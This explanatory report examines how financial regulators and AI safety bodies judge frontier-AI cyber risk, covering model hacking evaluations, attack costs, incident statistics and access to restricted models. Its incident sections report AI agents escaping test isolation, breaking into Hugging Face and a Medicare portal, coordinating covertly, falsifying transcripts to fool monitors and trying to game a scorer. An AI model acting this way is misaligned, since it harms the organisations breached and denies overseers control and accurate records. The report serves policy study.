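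The figures on software flaws come from companies that make or use the models. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had counted 23,019 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them, or about 7%, to the people who maintain the software. The Bank's report gives the larger number as a fact. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, was more careful in a July 9 letter to the Treasury Committee, writing that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified the flaws (Bailey, 2026). His wording is better because a possible flaw can turn out to be a false alarm.

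Even a count of completed repairs can mislead. Mozilla reported fixing 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reported a sixfold increase in Firefox security fixes. The bulletin may have used a different baseline or counted different bugs. Both figures show a large increase, but a regulator's risk model would give very different results depending on which one it used.

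The banks' own evidence includes many opinions, which show what worries the firms but not how much money they will lose. In the Bank's survey for the first half of 2026, taken before the latest models appeared, 82% of respondents named cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. In a more recent survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, 88% expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

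Firms also have to report serious incidents. They reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026, the second-highest monthly total in five years, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). The total alone cannot show whether AI caused the increase.

The most useful evidence may be what supervisors learn about each bank's defences. Bailey told the committee that he could not publish this evidence because it is confidential, and gave an overall assessment instead. Parliament cannot check that assessment, much as the Bank cannot check the summaries it gets from AI developers.

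### What the authorities asked firms to do

In May 2026, before the committee had published its scenarios, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. As the July report summarises it, they asked firms to act in five areas:

- Boards should understand the risks well enough to direct investment, including the replacement of software that its maker no longer supports.
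- Firms should find, rank and fix flaws faster and in larger numbers, using automation where it helps.
- They should know which outside software and services they depend on, including open-source code.
- They should limit who and what can reach their systems, and consider automated defences that can respond as fast as an AI-driven attack.
- They should be able to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

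The statement applies existing resilience rules to a new threat. Almost all of its advice would be worth following even if AI stopped improving, since replacing unsupported software also protects a bank from ordinary criminals. The authorities could therefore give this advice without agreeing on how likely the threat was or waiting for developers' data.

Small firms may struggle to follow it. The Bank notes that they often have fewer specialists and less money for cyber defence, and suggests that they may need shared tools.

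British firms already have to plan for "severe but plausible" disruption, and Bailey also argues in his letter that faster and larger attacks raise the threshold for "severe". To help firms recover, the Bank was considering whether the most important systems should have a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm reinstalls everything on empty machines, or a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down.

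In November the Bank, its supervisory arm and the FCA proposed guidance under which firms would have to be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch, without backups that an attacker might have damaged. Business Quarter says the guidance clarifies existing requirements rather than setting new ones. Firms can comment until February 26, 2027.

### How much does an attack cost?

In a bulletin published by the BIS, an organisation owned by central banks, Aldasoro and colleagues estimate what criminals would pay to run an AI-driven attack. Their figures matter for the Bank's scenarios because more people could use the models for attacks if attacks were cheap. The bulletin gives the views of its four authors, not those of the BIS.

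The cost estimate assumes that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens and multiplies that number by cloud companies' prices. The exact cost depends on how many of those tokens the model writes rather than reads, because written tokens are more expensive.

| Model | Estimated cost of an attack | Implied average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |
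| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.5 | About a fifth as much, or $1,000–$2,000 | $10–$20 |
| Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50–$100 | $0.50–$1 |

The bulletin does not give a source for its figure of 100 million tokens. But one of its charts uses results from "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in which AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If that is the source, the estimate is the cost of one attempt at AISI's test, whether or not the model succeeds.

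An attacker cares more about the cost of a success:

Cost per success = cost per attempt / probability of success

If a model priced like Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts, each success would cost about $17,000 to $33,000. Active defenders would probably raise that cost. The attacker would also have other expenses, such as buying stolen passwords or laundering the ransom.

The lowest figures need the most caution. AISI's own estimate of $46 for a run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 suggests that $50 to $100 is a realistic price for the tokens. But GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average. The bulletin gives no evidence that the cheapest models can finish such an attack, so $50 may pay for an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

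These problems do not change the broader conclusion that cost alone is unlikely to stop organised criminals, although it may stop amateurs. If a successful attack cost $100,000, ten times the highest estimate, a gang that expected a $1 million ransom would still find it worthwhile.

Aldasoro and colleagues also argue that AI may favour attackers even if both sides have equally good models, because a defender must protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. As evidence that the pace is rising, they count the critical software flaws that researchers publish. The number rose from about seven a day in 2018–2021 to ten in 2022–2025 and almost 20 between April 1 and May 18, 2026. They warn that the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have grown too, so AI does not explain the whole increase.

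### Simulating traders that sell together

The Bank also worries that AI could disrupt markets without any attack. If many funds let AI models manage their investments, and the models respond to bad news in the same way, the funds might all sell at once (known as herding) and turn a small fall in prices into a large one.

Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling their shares after bad news. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that more than 20 sell is below one in 1,000. If all 100 use the same model in the same way, there is a 90% chance that none of them sell and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of sellers is ten in both cases, so a regulator that studied one fund at a time would not see the difference.

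Breeden's letter describes work on simulating such traders. When MPs published it in April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the testing would focus on herding that could amplify selloffs. The Bank is now doing this work with the BIS and Germany's central bank through the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), launched in June. The project will put AI portfolio managers based on large language models into an artificial market alongside managers that follow fixed rules. Researchers will study how both kinds interpret information, allocate money and respond to limits. They will also look for conditions that make the AI managers act alike.

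BIS also plans to use *Project Logos* to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. Breeden suggests building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. The project summary describes the intended output as a proof of concept rather than a forecast.

Central banks can do much of this simulation without developers' internal data, since they can run open-weight models themselves and buy access to many closed ones. They would need other information to know whether the results apply to real markets. If every simulated manager has the same model and instructions, the experiment will probably exaggerate herding, because real funds have different clients and goals. Regulators can ask funds which models they use and for what, but they cannot control when a developer's update changes how a model trades.

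The problem is not yet urgent because, according to the July report, trading firms use more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other low-risk work, rather than to trade on its own. Central banks could use a simulation to find the danger before funds depend on the technology.

### Testing the banks themselves

In a stress test, an authority gives firms the same severe scenario and asks how they would cope. The US Federal Reserve tests whether banks would have enough capital in a severe recession. The Bank of England's Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test looks at whether firms can keep services running, and in 2027 it will include a scenario involving frontier AI. According to Business Quarter, the test will examine how individual institutions and the sector respond to disruption and restore services.

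Testing firms together can reveal weaknesses that separate tests miss. For example, five banks might use the same software supplier. Each can restore its payments within 24 hours with help from the supplier's engineers, so each passes its own test. But if the supplier can help only one bank at a time, an attack on all five could leave the last bank without payments for five days. The July report warns that suppliers may be unable to support all their clients at once.

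Bailey's letter therefore gives more weight to failures that hit many firms or suppliers at the same time. Aldasoro and colleagues similarly recommend exercises in which attackers get in through outside software and move faster than in the past.

The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into a firm's systems. This can produce stronger evidence than a discussion, because it can expose flaws in defences that the firm believes work.

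AI could also feature in the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, which follows a financial shock as it spreads between banks, insurers, investors and other firms. The current exercise, about private markets, already assumes that AI companies lose value and AI development slows. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites an unnamed person who says AI turmoil is an option for the next exercise, though another says the Bank has made no decision.

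### Do scenarios need probabilities?

Scenarios rarely help a government decide how much to spend on one risk rather than another. In December 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed agencies' first AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure, such as energy and water. All the assessments identified ways the sectors might use AI, but none fully measured the level of risk, which would have required estimating both the size of the harm and its probability. GAO found that, as a result, agencies could not fully match their protective measures to the risks. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance, and the department agreed.

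A minister choosing between a stand-in payment system and new flood defences also could not use the Bank's three scenarios to work out which would prevent more harm.

The case for scenarios is that they still help officials find weak defences, and that officials often need only a rough probability to decide on a particular defence. Suppose the stand-in payment system costs £20 million a year and would prevent £1 billion of losses in the worst case. It pays for itself if the worst case has more than a 2% chance of happening each year (£20 million / £1 billion). Two officials who put the chance at 5% and 20% would both build it. If their estimates were 0.5% and 5%, they would disagree, and only better evidence about the probability could settle the matter.

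Even a test that states no probability relies on an implicit one, because someone has decided which events are plausible. If the Bank assumes that attackers can disrupt five banks at once when the newest models would let them disrupt 50, the banks could pass the test and still be unprepared. Regulators can study the consequences of an attack largely without developers, but they need up-to-date evidence about AI to decide how severe an attack to imagine. Bailey has asked for more of that evidence, calling for countries, especially China, to cooperate more on testing new models before and after their release (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

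## What can recorded incidents tell a regulator about risk?

A regulator could judge how likely a scenario is by counting how often something similar has happened, as car insurers do with millions of past claims. AI incidents are much harder to count, because nobody keeps a complete record of them and the developer often holds the evidence that an AI was involved.

### Where the records come from

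| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | Events in the news, which software finds and groups | Events that no journalist hears about |
| Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database | Events that people submit and editors accept, usually with press reports as evidence | Events that nobody submits |
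| Police and cyber agencies | Crimes and break-ins that victims report | Victims who notice nothing or stay silent, and often whether AI played a part |
| Victims' disclosures | Break-ins that a victim detects and makes public | Usually, whose AI it was |
| Developers' threat reports and system cards | Misuse or misbehaviour that a company finds and chooses to publish | What the company overlooks or keeps to itself, and most use of downloaded models |
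| Searches of public posts and transcripts | Misbehaviour that someone has described in enough detail | Private use, and behaviour that the user didn't recognise |

Several of these sources depend on what companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and received two anonymously from companies. An AI agent found the other 24 by searching public documents. Twenty-one of those came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

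The number of public cases mostly shows which company publishes the most detail. Of these 24 cases, seven times as many involve Anthropic's agents as OpenAI's, and none involve Google's or Meta's. Yet The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that by September 2026 Google had become at least the fourth large developer that year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to admit that its AI had got into real organisations' systems. If regulators ranked companies by their number of public cases, they would give each one a reason to publish less. METR itself warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

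### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an agent has carried out 300 tasks without breaking into anyone's system. If its true rate of break-ins were 1% per task, it would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 300 independent tasks without one. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For any large number of independent trials, n, with no event:

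Upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / n

(The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.)

This assumes that someone would have noticed a break-in. If people notice only a share d of the events, the regulator sees them at a rate of d times the true rate, so the bound becomes:

Upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

| Share of events that people notice | Upper bound after 300 trials with none recorded |
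|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| One in two | 2% |
| One in five | 5% |
| One in twenty | 20% |

With one event in five noticed, the regulator would need 1,500 clean trials to bring the bound back down to 1%.

Outsiders rarely know how many tasks a company's agents have carried out, but they don't need that number to put an upper limit on the expected total of incidents. If the agents carried out n tasks and people notice a fraction d of incidents, a record with no incidents puts an upper limit of 3/(nd) on the rate per task. Multiplying by n gives a limit of 3/d on the expected total. If people notice one incident in five, a clean record is compatible with an expected total of up to 15 incidents, whether the agents carried out 300 tasks or 300 million.

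This helps in judging a claim Anthropic made in October 2026. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no intrusions into Australian sites like those by OpenAI's agents. Even in a search this large, the number of intrusions missed depends on the share of intrusions it would catch. The expected total is at most about three if the search would catch nine in ten, but it could be 30 if the search would catch only one in ten. Anthropic could measure this share by planting known examples among the records and counting how many the search finds, and a regulator could ask for that result without asking for the records.

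When two sources cover the same kind of incident, a regulator can use their overlap to estimate the share they miss. For example, one database might list 40 incidents from a certain year and another 30, with 12 appearing in both. The second database then contains 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it contains 30% of all incidents, its 30 entries imply a total of about 100. But two databases compiled from the same newspapers will overlap more than they would by chance. With 24 shared incidents instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 50, even if the true total were still 100.

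The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, which can be badly wrong for agents that communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. The agents had found a way to exchange messages on a message board, and over 90% of the 533 that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about five would have. Thousands of clean runs by isolated agents would therefore be weak evidence of what the same agents do together.

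### Why past counts mislead

Incident counts based on press reports depend on journalists' interest as well as on how many incidents occur. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (August 2026) covered a man whose AI assistant exploited a flaw in his gym's booking system when he asked it to book a session. The article connects the story to larger break-ins that AI companies had just disclosed, and probably nobody would have written about it a year earlier.

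Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents in one year and the press covers 5% of them. After a scandal, companies improve their controls and incidents fall to 60, but journalists are now looking for such stories and cover 15%. Recorded incidents rise from five to nine, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%.

Even a complete count can be out of date if agents' abilities are changing quickly. When METR compiled its catalogue, no agent in it had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. In the July attack, agents learned to run one command while their transcript (the record of their actions and reasoning) showed another. They had not found a way to erase old entries, and setting up the trick left traces, but an automated monitor that relied on the transcript could miss what they did next.

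If the rate of a type of incident doubles every four months, next year's average will be eight times last year's, so a regulator that relies on last year's average will underestimate the risk. It can avoid some of this error by counting only the newest models, but then it has less data. Suppose 300 trials produced no recorded incidents, but only 30 of them used the newest model. The upper bound on that model's incident rate is then 10%, or 50% if people notice only one incident in five.

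### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. It had turned off many of the models' safeguards for the tests, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. Some of the agents exploited flaws in an internal store of software packages to get online, then used logins they found there to break into Hugging Face.

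| Date | What happened | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the message board, and they let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5 | Staff found that someone had taken over the package store, and shut it down; tests resumed two days later | Nothing |
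| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | An AI agent system had attacked the company |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, told Hugging Face, and announced it the next day | Whose agents they were |
| August 5 | OpenAI presented its findings at a security conference | The agents had been using message boards since May |
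| August 26 | OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs | How the agents had cooperated and why, and which warnings OpenAI had missed |

The internal events are described in OpenAI's own technical report. According to the report, 56 days passed between staff first seeing this behaviour and the public learning that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

On July 16, a regulator could learn a lot from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, worked out how they got in, and recognised that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. It did not know which model was used, but thought that someone had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. Both guesses implied a criminal, but the actual cause was a developer's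 test. A regulator classifying the incident that day would probably have called it misuse and examined customer safeguards instead of how AI companies contain their own agents.

Identifying the agents took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored on another service, and warned Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in and had seen the address of OpenAI's package store during its own investigation. Hugging Face therefore had a useful clue, but its first disclosure did not connect that clue to OpenAI.

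The public at first knew of one affected service. OpenAI later admitted that the agents had also used logins they found online to enter four other services, according to MyJoyOnline. The public therefore knew about one in five of the affected services before OpenAI's admission. This happens to match the detection rate in the example with 300 trials, but a single incident is far too little to establish a general rate.

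Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's records were the only way to establish several facts:

- which models took part, and which safeguards OpenAI had removed
- that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack
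- what the agents had written in their reasoning about why they joined
- that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries
- that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May

The agents' reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would help them pass the hacking test, but Wijk and colleagues found that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and had already worked out the expected answers. They believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

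What the agents were trying to do affects how another attack could be prevented. If they had only been looking for answers, a developer could have reduced the danger by keeping the answers off the internet. But that would have made no difference to agents that already had the answers. Removing impossible tasks from the test might have helped, since most of the trouble began with agents that could not succeed honestly.

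Even this investigation left out much of what a regulator would need to estimate the chance of another incident. OpenAI set the period it covered, from June 26 to July 13. The agreed questions did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would do worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

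### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed its attackers within days, but the Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal, which publishes figures on the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it found a flaw in the portal and copied public and non-public files.

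Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the break-in happened on June 18 and that OpenAI reported it on September 10, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Those dates are 84 days apart, or 83 by Australian dates, because the break-in happened early on June 19 Canberra time.

| Stage | Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither OpenAI nor the government has noticed the break-in | June 19 to August 12 | 54 days |
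| OpenAI knows, but has not told the government | August 12 to September 10 | 29 days |
| OpenAI has told the government, but the public does not know | September 10 to September 24 | 14 days |

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then emailed an address for public reports of security flaws, but the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

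A duty to report incidents immediately, which Australia now plans to introduce, could have removed most of the 29 days between the company noticing the incident and reporting it. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company had not yet noticed the incident.

Public bodies can also be slow to report incidents. Services Australia, a government agency, reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, auditors found that it had sent 117 of those reports at least 50 days after it learned of the breach. A regulator that relies on official registers may therefore be using information that is months old.

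The Medicare case might not appear in some official records. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The privacy regulator's register covers personal information, but the portal held only general statistics.

Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of OpenAI pointing it out. The agency could examine its own system, but it needed OpenAI's records to learn that the intruder was an AI agent, what its task was, and that another agency had already refused to give it data. OpenAI says it found no sign of access to patient records. This claim is more credible than most because the government says the portal contained no such records.

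As of September, OpenAI's agents were known to have entered at least four Australian government sites, including Medicare, according to Infobae. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told parliament in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. If this monitoring catches incidents that OpenAI would once have missed, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if its agents behave no worse than before.

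## What happened when governments had to judge Claude Mythos Preview?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than most people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access but did not release the model to the public. AISI tested the model and published its results six days later. EU institutions, national cyber agencies and the European Central Bank (ECB) had to advise firms about the model without being able to try it. Comparing their work with AISI's gives a rough idea of what a public body gains from access.

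### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of misuse. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the company believed the model could make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic let 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use the model through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws before other developers' models caught up. According to it-sa 365 (2026), the licences Anthropic offered were worth about $100 million.

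These reasons explain why Anthropic did not sell the model to everyone, but not why AISI got it and the EU's agencies did not. Security may have been a factor, since any organization that holds the model becomes a target. The Decoder reports that when a journalist asked how the European Commission would protect such a model, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave no specifics. He also avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ever refused a request.

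The Decoder faults Europe for lacking a testing body at AISI's technical level. AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but rigid pay rules and slow hiring had made it hard to recruit specialists.

### What AISI found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test AISI used. In "capture the flag" tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

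The other tests required the model to combine many skills. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It was still making progress as it approached AISI's token limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit.

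Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the result provides little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", chance alone would produce an improvement this large about one time in five. The "Cooling Tower" result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that test before.

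AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and directed it to do so. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so even with direct access to the model, AISI could not determine whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, which is probably what matters most to a large bank.

### Five months of talks

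European agencies knew much less than AISI did when it published its results. Politico asked eight national cyber agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), confirmed it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said her agency had not tested the model but had learned about how it works from its developers, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026).

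| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| April 13 | AISI publishes its test results |
| May 6 | The European Parliament holds a hearing on Mythos, which Anthropic does not attend |
| May 11 | Politico reports that OpenAI has offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber |
| May 13 | AISI publishes results for a newer version of Mythos Preview |
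| May 29 | Anthropic and the Commission meet in San Francisco |
| June | News breaks that Anthropic has offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| July 7 | ENISA, the ECB and the Commission publish their advice and plans |
| September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic declined to attend the hearing because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the members of parliament (MEPs) that her office's "analysis of the model" had shown significant capabilities, although talks with Anthropic had not produced access. LaCasse, who reports on the hearing in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, does not explain what the analysis was based on. The office probably used Anthropic's documents, AISI's results and whatever Anthropic had told it in the four or five meetings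 they had held by mid-May.

The Commission could have learned something about Mythos from OpenAI's offer, because the two companies' models had similar abilities. Researchers at Germany's Max Planck Society helped develop ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn 898 known software flaws into working attacks. The society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 with 120, and the next best model with 15. A regulator that tested GPT-5.5 would therefore have underestimated Mythos, but by much less than one that could test only older models.

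After the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use it. ENISA did not get a model until September.

### What authorities told firms to do

Authorities without access to the model gave advice quickly. On April 16, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, warned firms to prepare for newly discovered flaws that they would have to fix quickly, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). The same day, the Isle of Man's cyber centre told organisations to install updates without delay, keep lists of their equipment and software, and remove exposed systems (CSC, *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement*, 2026).

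| Body | Main evidence about AI's hacking ability | Main advice or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own tests of Mythos Preview | Install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs |
| BSI | Conversations with Anthropic's developers | Expect "upheavals" in dealing with software flaws |
| CERT-EU, the cyber response team for EU institutions | Figures from AI companies, published research and its own experiment with public models | Fix critical flaws in exposed systems within days, and use AI to look for others |
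| ECB | Guidance from other agencies | Fix flaws faster, improve monitoring and check suppliers |
| ENISA | Other agencies' statements, industry research and talks with companies | Assume that attackers are already inside, and automate more of the defence |

The most detailed early response is CERT-EU's advice in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. CERT-EU relied on Anthropic's figures for Mythos itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Opus 4.6 had produced two.

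CERT-EU also had its own evidence. In the weeks before Anthropic's announcement, it had built a system of AI agents from publicly available models and told them to look for flaws in real applications. The agents consistently found exploitable flaws, which CERT-EU reported to the software's maintainers. The experiment showed that attackers with enough expertise could already build something similar, but it could not show what Mythos added.

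Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told euro-area banks in May that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). The ECB summoned the banks later that month. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chief executives, the board's chair (Buch, 2026) gave them until October 31 to submit plans. She also moved the deadline for an annual questionnaire on computer risks from September to the following February to free up staff.

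Buch lists guidance that banks can use, including CERT-EU's post, an advisory on frontier AI from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, and advice from Australia, Canada and the UK. She does not cite AISI's tests, but CERT-EU refers to AISI's analysis when it recommends basic defences, so some of the British evidence reached the ECB's list indirectly.

ENISA (2026) drew more on companies' experience. One unnamed company told the agency it recorded about 80 software flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day, roughly 90 times the earlier rate. Nobody outside the company can check this figure, and the company may have spent much more on looking for flaws. The figure is still useful evidence of the workload defenders could face, and ENISA got it without access to the model.

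Most of this advice matches AISI's. All of these bodies wanted firms to get the basics right, and several wanted them to fix flaws faster. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because much of their evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic or AISI. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, also relied on Anthropic's claims, and its *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the wrong launch date, April 14. If Anthropic had exaggerated and AISI had not tested the model, many agencies could have repeated the same mistake.

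### Where their conclusions differed

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, went further than AISI. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026) describes the most advanced models as able to carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. AISI's simulated networks are arguably complex, but they have no defenders. A bank that read only the ESRB's warning could easily conclude that testers had shown that such attacks work against networks like its own.

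ENISA expected open-weight models to reach a similar level of ability within 9 to 12 months. That would be between about February and July 2027, depending on whether the count starts from its first draft in May or from publication in July. AISI later estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on hacking, which would put the date between August and November 2026.

Kimi K3's one success in "The Last Ones" came in July, only three months after Mythos Preview's first. K3 completed fewer steps on average, so it had not caught up, but ENISA's estimate now looks too optimistic for attacks on weak networks. Access to Mythos would not have helped ENISA much, because the estimate depends mainly on how fast open-weight models improve, and anyone can test those.

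The authorities also differed in how firmly they acted. Unlike the ECB, the Bank of England set no public deadlines for banks, Canepa reports in a July Reuters article, even though AISI had briefed the British public on its own test results. Such a decision probably depends more on a supervisor's powers and habits than on whether its government has tested the model.

### Did Europe need the model to assess the risk?

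The Decoder argues that without solid technical details, regulators have limited ability to assess risks and decide which defences come first. Daniel Privitera, who runs the Berlin non-profit KIRA, saw the affair as an early sign of how much access to such models will matter, and said Europe had no plan for securing that access.

Yet European authorities did assess the risk well enough to give sensible advice. Within a week of the announcement, they had AISI's results and Anthropic's system card. They could tell a bank to replace unsupported software without knowing whether Mythos Preview succeeds in 7% or 65% of attempts on a simulated network. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told MEPs that companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models, and that frontier AI was not "doomsday" for security.

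This is a weak test of their assessment, though, because the advice would have been right even if Mythos had been half as capable. Access should matter more for expensive or risky measures, where the decision depends on how large the threat is.

ENISA, for example, warns that critical service providers may have to install some fixes without waiting for human approval, even though a faulty fix can take down a system. Suppose an automatic fix has a one-in-500 chance of causing a €1 million outage, so its expected cost is €2,000. If a break-in would cost €20 million, skipping approval is worthwhile when waiting would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.01 percentage points (€2,000 / €20 million).

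An official can't get that probability from Anthropic's system card or from AISI's tests on undefended networks. A European agency with access to Mythos could have tried to estimate it by running the model against a copy of a bank's network while the bank's defenders protected it. The agency would have learned more from this than from repeating AISI's tests.

### How far public evidence could go

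Two months after the launch, researchers used public evidence to estimate how large an advance Mythos Preview was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one scale, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on this scale, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

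The public evidence was less clear on how good the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws found in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws may be mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

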